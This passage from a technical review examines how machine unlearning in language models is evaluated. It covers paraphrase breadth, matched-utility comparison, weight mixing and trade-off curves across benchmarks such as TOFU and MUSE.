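Yang used only reworded questions, so those runs can't show how much more the models forgot on the trained wording. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* for models that take both images and text. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The model unlearns each one from five images and is tested on ten others with reworded questions.

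In the example Chew and colleagues present, accuracy on the forget set was well below accuracy on held-out examples of the same things. On the retain set, accuracy was higher on the training examples than on the held-out ones. Scoring the training examples would therefore have exaggerated both the forgetting and the retention. They plot these gaps as curves but don't give numbers for their size.

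With the same data and training settings, the gap was much larger when the question depended on a photograph than when it named the subject in text. Photos of the Tokyo Tower can differ in viewpoint, background and style, while most text questions about it contain its name. Rewording a text question is therefore a fairly easy test of how broadly a model has forgotten, and a model that passes it may still fail a harder one.

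### From questions to biographies

A change of format is a harder test. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (April 2025), Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on the biographies of 10,000 fictitious people. For half of the people, the training data also included questions and answers. The models answered questions about the other half, for whom they had seen only biographies, with about 80% accuracy.

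The researchers then made the models forget one attribute at a time, such as employer, for some of the people in that second half. The forget set contained only questions and answers. To check whether the facts survived outside that format, they had the models continue biographies that were cut off just before the employer should appear.

Twenty passes of gradient ascent with a retain term brought accuracy on the questions below 20%. Accuracy on the biographies also fell, to a level that depended on how often a person had appeared in training. It remained about 20 points higher for people whose biographies had been ten times as frequent, although the two groups had lost about the same accuracy on questions. SimNPO gave similar results. After refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", biography accuracy never fell below 98%. Krishnan and colleagues think the models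 simply memorized the new reply, which is almost exactly the overfitting account.

These results show that forgetting on questions is weak evidence of forgetting in general. They are weaker evidence about the effect of strength, because the paper follows each objective at one chosen setting and doesn't match the objectives for unlearning strength. Strength is also unmatched in its comparison of model sizes. Larger models kept more of the biographies for a given loss on questions, which Krishnan and colleagues take as a sign that erasing facts gets harder with size. But the larger models may have kept more because their unlearning was weaker, since the two larger models used a lower learning rate than the two smaller ones ($8\times10^{-5}$ versus $2\times10^{-4}$) and a higher retain weight (25 versus 20).

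The researchers found a similar split in OLMo-7B, an open model with published training data. They made it forget real facts, including national capitals. In one test, they asked it reworded questions. In the other, they showed it a question with its answer and measured the probability it gave to "True". For facts that were common in the training data, the model sometimes failed the reworded question while its true-or-false score stayed at 99% or more of the original value.

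How a model learned a fact also affects how broadly it forgets. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares models that learned each fact from one description with models that learned it from several paraphrases. Unlearning worked better on the paraphrased facts across four combinations of model and dataset. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, where people with more biographies were harder to forget. But facts about those people were both repeated more often and worded in more ways, so repetition may have outweighed any benefit from variety. Either way, two papers that apply the same objective at the same strength can report different breadth of forgetting because their models learned the facts differently.

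### From running text to questions

MUSE changes the format in the opposite direction, because the forget set is running text and the harder test consists of questions. Shkabrii and colleagues ran seven methods on the news articles at many settings and scored every run on both the text and the questions. One of the seven, PINT, is their own. It trains the model so that its internal state at each point in a forgotten text carries as little information as possible about the next token.

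PINT kept 91% of the original utility while reducing word-for-word recall to the level of a model that had never seen the articles. On questions about the same articles, no method reached that model's level without losing at least a third of its utility. Within the same runs, models therefore stop reproducing the text long before they lose its content, and the stronger unlearning needed to remove the content also damages other knowledge.

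*DUSK* (2025) describes a similar lag. It stopped each method at the first pass where the score for retained knowledge fell below 70. By then, some methods had suppressed verbatim recall, but the models still answered questions whose answers appeared only in the forget set.

### Related facts

Forgetting a fact may require forgetting others that someone could infer it from. If a model no longer states where a person lives but still names the school their children walk to, the deletion has done little to hide the person's location. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore compares the usual score for the target fact with a stricter one that accounts for such supporting facts.

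In tests on Llama-3-8B, the gap between the two scores widened with more passes (up to ten for most methods), while utility stayed largely intact. The extra training therefore mainly affected the target fact, as the overfitting account predicts. This result is also consistent with the shared-weights account, since the gap in the invented example opens at step 10 and closes only at step 25.

A second experiment in the same paper supports the shared-weights explanation. When the researchers enlarged the forget set, the gap stayed large for as long as utility was stable. With still larger forget sets, the model began to lose the supporting facts too and the gap shrank, but by then general utility was falling and the model was also losing facts unrelated to the request.

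### Answers at three strengths

Accuracy scores don't show how a model fails. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues published the answers that PINT models gave to three questions from TOFU's 10% forget set. They kept the learning rate fixed and changed only the weight on the forget term.

| Question | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work by Hsiao Yun-Hwa that reflects her life | Invented | Invented | Empty |
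| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's gender identity | Correct | Invented | Empty |
| Themes in Elvin Mammadov's books | Mostly correct | Gibberish | Empty |

At the weak setting, the model repeats the training answer about Hsiao's identity word for word. At the moderate setting, it outputs that she is "part of a heterosexual couple", followed by incoherent text. For Mammadov's books, the weak setting still produces two of the three correct themes, identity and sexuality, while the moderate setting produces a string of broken words. Answers do not always go from correct to invented to incoherent as unlearning gets stronger, because even at the weak setting the model answers the question about Hsiao's work with an invented official on a Chinese planning committee.

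Of the three settings, the moderate one comes closest to a model that never saw these authors. Both answer fluently but wrongly, as expected of a model that has to guess. The strong setting goes past this target. Shkabrii and colleagues correctly note that an empty answer reveals nothing about the forgotten facts, and a privacy request may call for exactly that.

All three questions use the original wording, so the answers illustrate the strength of unlearning but don't measure its breadth. They do show why overly strong unlearning can easily produce breadth. A model that returns nothing about these authors also fails every paraphrased question about them, and it gets the same perfect score on a test confined to the forget set whether or not it also returns nothing about other authors. Shkabrii and colleagues report that answers on retained data stayed fluent at the strong setting, which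 rules out a general collapse, although fluent answers can still be wrong.

### The control that tells broad forgetting from damage

To detect indiscriminate forgetting, researchers need to test retained facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones, also in held-out wording. They can then subtract one loss from the other:

$$\text{selective forgetting} = \text{drop on forgotten facts} - \text{drop on retained facts}.$$

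GEMMU's held-out scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images, show how much it matters to subtract the drop in the retained score. On multiple-choice questions about photographs, gradient ascent lowered the score for things to forget from 74.9 to 64.8 and the score for things to keep from 72.3 to 61.0. Selective forgetting is therefore $10.1 - 11.3$, or about $-1$ point. On open-ended text questions, gradient ascent lowered the forget score much further, from 70.5 to 19.3, but it also lowered the retained score from 68.8 to 19.5, so the broad forgetting is again almost entirely general damage to the model.

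After Chew and colleagues tuned each method, gradient difference lowered the two photograph scores from 74.9 to 4.3 and from 72.3 to 48.5. The difference between these drops is about 47 points of selective forgetting, but the method also did serious damage. In many of the untuned settings, the model lost as much retained knowledge as target knowledge.

The control fails if the retained facts are too different from the forgotten ones. Judged by the world-facts column alone, the forgetting in Yang's five-pass run would have looked perfectly selective. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows the same problem with a method called JensUn, applied to TOFU's 5% forget set in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The score on the hardest paraphrases of the forgotten facts fell from 90.5 to 0, the best possible result. MMLU, the general exam, stayed at about 45, but the score on paraphrased questions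 about retained facts fell from 42.9 to 1.1. The paper subtracts the percentage drop on retained facts from the percentage drop on forgotten facts, which gives JensUn 2.7 points out of 100. NPO gets 36.9, although its forgetting looked much weaker on the paraphrases of forgotten facts alone.

The control can also fail if the retained facts were part of the retain set during unlearning. In the GPT-2 experiments, accuracy on the retain set never dropped below 99%, but accuracy on questions about people in neither set fell by 25%. The retain term had not protected similar knowledge outside the retain set.

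TOFU's forget quality score doesn't solve the problem either, because it is computed only on the forget set. After two passes over the 10% forget set, Yang's Llama model had a forget quality of 0.72 out of a possible 1, but its overall utility had dropped to 0.06. One pass later, forget quality was close to zero, so the model had resembled the comparison model on this statistic only briefly, while it was collapsing.

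bioS, the test with fictitious people's occupations and majors, comes close to an ideal control, since the retained facts concern the same people and the test uses two phrasings that never appeared in training. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so by breadth alone they were about equal. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU but only to 97% with PINT. Tuning RMU's layers and settings did not remove the difference, which suggests that strength is not the whole explanation.

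### Separating strength from the objective

No published study appears to have separated how much of the variation in breadth comes from unlearning strength and how much from the objective. The studies above either vary strength within one objective or compare objectives at settings that may differ in strength. The models that Dorna and colleagues released could be used to estimate both contributions. Their collection of more than 450 models includes roughly 400 unlearned ones, which they produced with eight methods over a range of learning rates and loss weights.

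An analyst would first need to test every model on the original forget-set questions, reworded versions of them, and reworded questions about retained authors. The drop on reworded forget-set questions would measure breadth. The drop on questions about retained authors could measure strength, since strength has to be judged by its effects. The analyst would then predict breadth from the objective alone, from strength alone, and from both together.

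Suppose the objective alone explains 40% of the variance in breadth, strength alone explains 65%, and the two together explain 75%. Strength then adds 35 percentage points to what the objective explains, and the objective adds 10 to what strength explains. The remaining 30 points are shared because some objectives tend to produce stronger runs than others, and no calculation on these models could assign those points to one cause.

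Forgetting probably does not vary linearly with the settings. When Chew and colleagues applied refusal training to images of fruit, learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ left accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged after eight passes, and only $2\times10^{-4}$ worked. The analysis should therefore fit a curve and allow it to differ between objectives.

Part of the collection would also support a simpler comparison, because five objectives share nine combinations of settings. Gradient difference, NPO, two forms of refusal training and training on invented alternative answers all have runs at learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, each with retain weights of 1, 2 and 5. Comparing the objectives within each combination would show how much breadth varies when the settings are equal, and accounting for the drop on retained authors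 would show how much of that variation reflects unequal strength.

The result would hold for one 1-billion-parameter model and one benchmark of fictitious authors. It would also need repeat runs with new random seeds to separate chance differences between runs from other variation that neither strength nor the objective explains.

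## Comparing objectives at the same loss of utility

A matched-utility comparison brings models to the same utility loss and only then compares how much they have forgotten. To see why this can remove the effect of unlearning strength, suppose a run of strength $s$ lowers the log-probability of the forgotten answers by $sb$ on reworded questions, and lowers that of the answers the model should keep by $sa$. If every run has to end at the same retained drop $R$, then $s = R/a$, and the drop on reworded questions is

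$$R\,\frac{b}{a}.$$

The amount of forgetting on new wordings per unit of utility lost doesn't depend on unlearning strength if both grow in proportion as strength increases. In that case, a higher learning rate can't improve the ratio. In real runs they grow only roughly in proportion, so strength can still affect the ratio somewhat.

### Ways of matching utility

The most direct way to equalise the loss of utility is to stop every run at the same threshold. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured the KL divergence between each unlearned model's predictions and the original model's on 128 held-out Wikipedia passages, and used the last checkpoint at which it was at most 0.01. They preferred this measure to the loss on the retain set because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning. Their results show that the gap between methods at equal utility can depend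 on the task. Only their own method removed much hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the older methods removed as much of a tendency to assist with animal abuse as theirs did, although brief retraining then restored the behaviour.

Researchers can also save checkpoints and pick the one nearest the threshold. Suppose a model answers 90% of retained questions before unlearning, the threshold is 81%, and three successive checkpoints score 88%, 86% and 78%. Stopping at the threshold gives the 86% checkpoint and picking the nearest gives the 78% checkpoint, but neither is close to 81%. Scores can differ much more between neighbouring hyperparameter settings. In the sweep by Zhou and colleagues, grade-school scores collapsed between two neighbouring learning rates, so no model would have been near a threshold set between those scores.

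Some papers only limit the loss of utility instead of matching it across methods, which is a weaker control. For each method, *ShadowBench* (2026) tries five learning rates for up to three passes and rejects checkpoints whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, exceeds 100. Models with perplexities of 20 and 95 would both pass, so a difference in how far their unlearning generalizes could still reflect unlearning strength rather than the objective. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) likewise aims for at least 40% on one of its retention scores, then prefers checkpoints that reveal less than 4% of the forgotten knowledge over ones with slightly better retention.

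Mixing averages each unlearned model's weights with the original model's until utility is back at the threshold, without changing the unlearning runs.

### Unlearning with control

Wang and colleagues built a whole evaluation on mixing, which they call unlearning with control. With $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ for the weights before and after unlearning, the mixed model is

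$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the unlearned one. Values in between shorten the total change in the weights without altering its direction. Wang and colleagues look for the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$E_r(\theta(\alpha)) \ge \tau\,E_r(\theta_{\text{before}}),$$

where $E_r$ is extraction strength on 400 TOFU questions that are outside the forget set and played no part in unlearning. They set $\tau$ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5. The Llama model scored 0.828 on these questions before unlearning, so a mixed model has to score at least 0.745. They then compare extraction strength on the forget set.

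They find $\alpha$ by binary search. The search starts at 0.5, moves up if the mixed model retains enough utility and down if it doesn't, and halves the step each time.

Retuning each method until it hits the target means searching different hyperparameters for each method and doing a new unlearning run for every attempt, while mixing needs only one finished run. Wang and colleagues also found that model behaviour was very sensitive to hyperparameters, and that even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough retention. Extraction strength changed smoothly with $\alpha$ in their examples, so mixing should be able to get close to any target.

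Mixing can only weaken unlearning, though, so no choice of $\alpha$ can make a model forget more than it did in the unlearning run. For example, when Wang and colleagues ran the KL variant of gradient ascent at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ on TOFU's 5% forget set, the Llama model's extraction strength stayed at 0.774, its value before unlearning.

### Rankings on original and reworded questions

Mixing can erase a large apparent advantage in breadth. The KL variant and NPO both have a KL retain term in this paper, so they differ mainly in the forget loss. On the 10% forget set with Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on reworded questions was 0.022 for the KL variant and 0.123 for NPO before mixing. The KL variant seemed to forget much more broadly, but it had also kept only 48% of the original extraction strength on reworded questions about retained facts, compared with 85% for NPO. After mixing,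 both scored 0.124 on the reworded forget-set questions.

The table gives the Llama-2-7B scores after mixing. Each cell shows extraction strength on the forget set, first in its original wording and then reworded.

| Objective | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.774 / 0.413 | 0.831 / 0.310 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.703 / 0.477 | 0.492 / 0.242 |
| Gradient difference | 0.339 / 0.317 | 0.098 / 0.120 |
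| KL variant | 0.095 / 0.152 | 0.279 / 0.124 |
| NPO | 0.110 / 0.278 | 0.370 / 0.124 |
| Refusal training | 0.550 / 0.350 | 0.740 / 0.344 |
| RMU | 0.403 / 0.388 | 0.753 / 0.320 |

On the 10% forget set, gradient difference, the KL variant and NPO score 0.098, 0.279 and 0.370 in the original wording (lower means more thorough removal). On reworded questions they score 0.120, 0.124 and 0.124, so gradient difference's large advantage over NPO is confined to the text used in unlearning. All three models kept about 94% of their retained score in the original wording, so unequal retention doesn't explain the gap there. On reworded questions NPO kept 96% and the other two about 90%, so NPO might have come out slightly ahead at exactly equal retention.

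This agreement depends on the retain weight Wang and colleagues chose for each objective. Across the eight weights they tried, the reworded score ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 for gradient difference, from 0.12 to 0.26 for the KL variant, and from 0.12 to 0.32 for NPO. Part of that spread comes from uneven retention after mixing, but the retain weight still seems to have mattered more than the choice among these three objectives.

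Other gaps on reworded questions remain. RMU scored 0.320 on the 10% forget set, slightly above the original model's 0.310, so by this test it had forgotten nothing. It also kept less of its performance than NPO on reworded retained questions (92% versus 96%), so weaker unlearning can't explain its higher score. Wang and colleagues tried RMU at other layers and with other values of $c$, but the lowest score was 0.219, still well above 0.124.

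The KL variant also beat NPO on the 5% forget set. Both models retain 87% in the original wording and 91% on reworded questions. They score about the same on the original forget-set questions, but on the reworded ones the KL variant scores 0.152 and NPO 0.278. Here the difference appears only in breadth, the reverse of the 10% case. This is some evidence that the two forget losses really differ, though not strong evidence, because the paper gives one score per setting and no measure of chance variation. NPO's own search also included a run with a retain weight of 50 instead of 20, which scored 0.209 at about the same retention and so closes more than half of the gap.

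Plain gradient ascent gave the oddest result. On the 5% forget set, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.477 on reworded questions, compared with 0.413 for the model before unlearning. It had also lost about a quarter of its retained score on reworded questions. Lowering the probability of the trained sentence may have made other wordings of the same fact more likely. Wang and colleagues point to excessive unlearning. Their training curves for this case show extraction strength dropping to zero early while the loss keeps falling, so the later steps only add damage. Mixing then has to shrink the whole update to restore retention, which also undoes most of the forgetting.

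Wang and colleagues conclude that variants of gradient ascent with a well-tuned retain term can compete with newer objectives. Their scores on reworded questions support this, but don't show that the older objectives are better. Across two models and three sizes of forget set, the KL variant forgot more than NPO in four of six cases and gradient difference did so in three, though both counts include the near-tie with the 10% forget set.

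They also call the retain term indispensable. That fits the result on the 5% forget set but not the result on the 1% set, where plain gradient ascent had the lowest reworded score of the six methods on Llama-2-7B, 0.023, while keeping 94% of its retained score.

### How closely the models match

Dividing each mixed model's retention score by the original model's shows how well the procedure worked. The table covers all six methods and all three forget sets.

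| Model and wording | Target | Lowest retention | Highest retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, reworded | 90% | 76% | 100% |
| Phi-1.5, original | 95% | 86% | 101% |
| Phi-1.5, reworded | 95% | 83% | 101% |

The search probably causes some of this spread, because it returns the last $\alpha$ it tried, whether or not that value met the target. For example, if 0.5 passes, 0.75 fails, and the search ends after 0.625 fails, it returns 0.625. Returning the last value that passed would guarantee that the models meet the target, and more steps would bring them closer to it.

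A ten-point mismatch in retention could produce a difference of about 0.1 in forget-set score between two equally good methods. For gradient difference on the 5% forget set, Wang and colleagues report results at both $\tau = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.9$. Between these thresholds, the Llama model's retention in the original wording rose from 58% to 91% and its forget-set score rose from 0.003 to 0.330, or about 0.01 for each percentage point of retention.

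The scores on original and reworded questions may come from different mixed models. For one RMU setting on the 1% forget set, the appendix lists 89% retention in the original wording and exactly zero on reworded questions. A single model seems unlikely to produce both, so Wang and colleagues probably searched for $\alpha$ separately for each kind of question, although the paper doesn't say so. If they did, comparisons between objectives on the same kind of question would still be valid. But the two scores for gradient difference on the 10% forget set, 0.098 and 0.120, would belong to two different models, and the gap between them would be weak evidence of how narrowly either model forgot. A developer can release only one model, so a stricter test would fix a single $\alpha$ and report both scores for it.

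### Whether a mixed model resembles a gently trained one

If log-probabilities changed in proportion to the weights and every step pointed the same way, mixing would be the same as stopping early. In the earlier invented example, each step lowers the log-probability of the trained wording by 1, the new wording by 0.4 and the retained fact by 0.2, so the drops after 60 steps are 60, 24 and 12. Mixing with $\alpha = 25/60$ reduces them to 25, 10 and 5, the same as after 25 steps.

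Real unlearning runs change direction. When a run goes too far, its late steps may do little except damage the model, and mixing shrinks those steps along with the useful early ones instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues' tests of early stopping show that the number of training passes matters even after a model is mixed back toward the original. They trained Llama-2-7B with the KL variant on the 5% forget set for different numbers of passes, then mixed each resulting model with the original. When tested on the original wording, the two-pass model did better than the five-pass model on both measures. It kept 96% of its retained score with a forget-set score of 0.023, while the five-pass model kept 87% with a score of 0.095. One pass was too few, with a forget-set score of 0.581 at 90% retention.

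On reworded questions, the scores after one, two and five passes were 0.380, 0.014 and 0.152. The two-pass model kept less than the five-pass model, 85% versus 91%, so part of its advantage may come from this mismatch. But the number of passes changed the mixed model's breadth of forgetting at least as much as switching from the KL variant to NPO did. Mixing reduces the effect of strength but doesn't remove it, so an objective run for too long will still look worse than it is.

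A more direct test would train one model gently, mix another to the same utility, and then examine the models on the straight line between their weights. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes two models as linearly connected if the loss stays low along that line, and cites earlier work linking stronger linear connectivity to greater similarity in how the two models work. If utility collapsed halfway along the line, mixing and gentle training would have led to different solutions, even though the two models scored the same.

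### The choice of threshold and utility score

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 5% forget set with $\tau$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and report that the ranking on the original wording stays the same. That is nearly true for Phi-1.5, but with Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent is third of the six methods at the two lower thresholds and last at 0.9, while NPO rises from fourth to second. NPO's rise is hard to interpret because its model at $\tau = 0.6$ retained less than its model at 0.9 but remembered more of the forget set (0.281 versus 0.116). With smooth mixing of a single run, the model that retained less should also have remembered less of the forget set. Gradient ascent's fall is easier to explain, since a method that removes wanted and unwanted facts together can look good only when the threshold permits a lot of damage.

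Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, also found that the ranking can change with the threshold. GRU (gradient rectified unlearning) keeps the objective but changes the update. It checks whether a step along the forget gradient $g_f$ would raise the retain loss, which happens when $g_f\cdot g_r$ is negative. If so, it replaces $g_f$ with

$$g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r,$$

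which removes the part of the step that works against retention. The researchers applied GRU to gradient ascent and NPO on Phi-1.5, then mixed every model until it kept 85, 90 or 95% of TOFU's model utility. The table shows the logarithm of forget quality on the 5% forget set. The best possible value is 0, and the original model scored −28.8.

| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
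|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

Without GRU, NPO beats gradient ascent at every level of utility. At 90% and above, gradient ascent is barely distinguishable from the original model, so nearly all its forgetting depended on the loss of utility. With GRU, gradient ascent is slightly ahead of NPO at 85% but behind at 90% and 95%. The ranking therefore depends on the threshold, which is one reason to compare objectives over all levels of utility. On the 10% forget set, NPO with GRU led at all three levels.

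GRU improved forget quality in all twelve comparisons, six on each forget set, which is good evidence that a method can make a difference at matched utility. But GRU uses gradients from the retain set, while plain gradient ascent and NPO use no retain data. NPO with a retain term, mixed to the same three utility levels, would have been a fairer baseline.

The utility score matters as much as the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, report both model utility and extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set. Three of their models have almost identical model utility, at 0.624 (the original had 0.635):

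| Objective | Model utility | Extraction strength kept on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.624 | 67% |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.624 | 80% |
| Weighted token-level NPO | 0.624 | 60% |

Weighted gradient ascent puts less weight on tokens that are already improbable, and the NPO variant does something similar token by token. These models have the same model utility even though their extraction strengths differ by 20 points. Model utility includes performance on real authors and world facts, so it can hide losses on the fictitious authors. Sondej and colleagues used divergence on Wikipedia text, which could similarly miss damage to harmless biology, although they chose it for its stability and also checked MMLU.

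Extraction strength also has a weakness as a utility score because it requires an exact match. Dorna and colleagues object that unlearning with control uses extraction strength to measure both forgetting and utility, and does not check whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forget set.

### Matching on forgetting instead

Researchers can also bring all models to the same level of forgetting and compare the loss of utility. This suits deletion requests, which specify what to remove, but it can rank two objectives differently for breadth than matching on utility does. Suppose each step of objective A lowers log-probabilities by 1 in the trained wording, 0.4 in a new wording and 0.2 on retained facts, and each step of B lowers them by 1, 0.5 and 0.4. When both have dropped by 20 in the trained wording, the new wording has dropped by 8 under A and 10 under B, so B looks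 broader. If the two are instead compared when each has lost 4 on retained facts, A looks broader, because the new wording has dropped by 8 under A and only 5 under B.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, compared unlearning methods at similar levels of forgetting. Their method leaves a large model unchanged and adjusts its outputs by the change that unlearning causes in a smaller model's outputs. To compare it with ordinary unlearning of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, they adjusted each learning rate until the model's ROUGE score on the forget set was close to 38.9, the score of a model retrained without the ten authors to be forgotten. The table shows the results for ordinary unlearning, all on a scale of 0 to 100. Probability is that of the correct answer, and a higher truth ratio on the forget set means more forgetting.

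| Objective | Forget ROUGE | Forget probability | Forget truth ratio | Retain ROUGE | Retain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 98.3 | 49.5 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 15.2 | 65.6 | 95.8 | 97.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.8 | 3.4 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 8.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38.9 | 2.1 | 51.9 | 56.8 | 58.9 |
| KL variant | 39.8 | 3.1 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 8.4 |
| Refusal training | 38.1 | 92.5 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 95.3 |

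Refusal training has the highest retain ROUGE, at 85.0, while no other objective reaches 57. But its model still assigns a probability of 92.5 to the answers it was meant to forget, so it has learned to withhold them and has hardly forgotten them. Matching on ROUGE made very different models look equal. The other three objectives differ by less than six points in retain ROUGE, but retain probability is about seven times as high with gradient difference as with either of the other two.

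The truth ratio is the closest this experiment comes to a test of breadth, because it uses paraphrased answers. At equal ROUGE on the forget set, all four objectives score between 51.9 and 53.4, less than a quarter of the way from the original model's 49.5 to the retrained model's 65.6. Refusal training and gradient ascent both score 53.3, even though the resulting models assign the forgotten answers probabilities of 92.5 and 3.4 respectively. The truth ratio may therefore be too insensitive to detect a difference in breadth, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the choice of objective hardly affects it.

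## Comparing whole curves of forgetting against utility

Researchers can avoid picking a utility threshold by running each objective at many strengths and comparing the whole range of results, from models that have barely forgotten anything to models that have forgotten everything they should.

### From single runs to a trade-off curve

Each unlearning run produces a model with a forgetting score and a utility score, which give one point on a plot of utility against forgetting. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. A method's trade-off curve is the set of its runs that no other run of the same method dominates.

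The same test applies to runs of different methods. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model on vague substitute answers instead of lowering the probability of the correct ones. They compared this with older objectives on invented private facts, using Llama-2-7B and one setting per method. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|
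| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| NPO with prediction loss on the retain set | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 |

ReLearn dominates NPO with the KL term, but neither ReLearn nor NPO with the prediction loss dominates the other. With only one setting per method, we can't tell whether a weaker NPO run would keep more than 0.74 of the retained facts at a forgetting score of 0.88, or far less.

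One method's curve dominates another's if its utility is at least as high at every level of forgetting and higher at some level. The dominating method is then at least as good, however much the user needs the model to forget or retain. If the curves cross, the better method depends on that requirement.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this dependence, but with single points instead of curves. In one TOFU test with GPT-2 Medium, its proposed method, GraphSU, left 46.8% of the forgotten content exposed at a perplexity of 3.3 on retained text. GRU left 38.1% exposed, but at a perplexity of 79.1. GraphSU is the better choice under any perplexity limit from 5 to 50, and GRU is better if there is no limit.

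Evaluating checkpoints gives many points from one run. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, plotted utility against forget quality over successive passes for several objectives on TOFU. Such a path covers only one learning rate and one set of loss weights, so it is not yet a trade-off curve. Its later points can also be worse than earlier ones on both scores, for instance when a model collapses, as Yang's model did on the 10% forget set.

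Trade-off curves also don't show how hard it was to find the good settings. *Unilogit* (2025) plots results on MUSE's news articles for many learning rates. The line for its own method is smooth, while those for NPO and UNDIAL (described below) are uneven. Removing the dominated runs would make every line descend steadily. An objective with one good setting among thirty could then have the same curve as one that works at nearly any setting.

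### Crossing curves and the area beneath them

To compare curves with a single number, researchers often compute the area under each one. They first rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target, such as a model that never saw the forget set, scores 1. Utility becomes a fraction of the original model's. Let $U(f)$ be the highest utility among all runs that forget at least $f$. The area is

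$$A = \int_0^1 U(f)\,df.$$

A run that forgets more than required still meets the requirement, so $U(f)$ is a step function that never rises as $f$ increases. The area under this curve is 1 if some run reaches the target without losing utility, and 0 if no run forgets anything.

Suppose two methods have three runs each on their curves:

| Forgetting | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
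| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first step of each staircase is 0.5 wide, the second 0.4 and the third 0.1, so the areas are

$$A_A = 0.5(0.95) + 0.4(0.80) + 0.1(0.40) = 0.835,$$

$$A_B = 0.5(0.98) + 0.4(0.70) + 0.1(0.60) = 0.830.$$

A's area under the curve is larger than B's by a negligible 0.005. But a hospital that must remove a patient's records completely should choose B, which keeps 60% of the utility at full forgetting, while A keeps 40%. If a forgetting level of 0.9 is enough, A is better by ten points. At 0.5, B is slightly better.

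Matching on utility gives equally mixed results. If the model has to keep at least 75% of its utility, A reaches a forgetting level of 0.9 and B reaches only 0.5. If it has to keep only 50%, A still reaches 0.9 but B reaches 1. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could truthfully present either method as forgetting more broadly, depending on which comparison it chose.

The area under the curve gives every level of forgetting the same weight, whether or not anyone would want a model at that level. In the example, more than half of each area comes from forgetting below 0.5, where the methods hardly differ. Computing the area only over levels that would satisfy a deletion request is more useful, and so is showing the curves themselves.

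### A normalized area on new wordings

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* uses an area to separate how broadly a model forgets from how much it forgets the original text. It scores a model by the probability it gives to a correct statement or answer. One curve uses the original training wording, and a second uses paraphrases that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

The study varied the strength of two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. For gradient ascent, the researchers changed the number of steps. For task vectors, they overtrained a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model, adjusting the multiple to control the strength.

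Let $u$ be the current score on the facts to forget divided by its value before unlearning, and $r$ the same fraction for the facts to keep. The normalized area is

$$\int_0^1 r\,du.$$

If both scores fall at the same rate, $r$ equals $u$ and the area is 0.5. If the model loses every target fact before any fact it should keep, the area is 1.

In the simple model from the matched-utility comparison, a run of strength $s$ lowers log-probabilities by $sb$ on new wordings of the forgotten facts and by $sa$ on retained facts. Then $u = e^{-sb}$ and $r = e^{-sa}$, so $r = u^{a/b}$ and

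$$\int_0^1 u^{a/b}\,du = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The normalized area does not depend on unlearning strength. With the earlier values of 0.4 for $b$ and 0.2 for $a$, it is 0.67 however long the run continues.

On unseen paraphrases, the areas ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 for models that had learned each fact from separate sentences or questions, so both methods removed the target facts only somewhat faster than the rest. Across 24 pairings with the same model, data and unlearning text, task vectors had the larger area in 16, tied in 3 and had the smaller area in 5. Their average lead was about 0.03. Unequal strength probably does not explain this lead, because each area covers a whole range of strengths, but the lead is small and reported without error bars. The only published setting that varies along each curve is the one that controls strength, so a search over learning rates might close or widen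 the gap.

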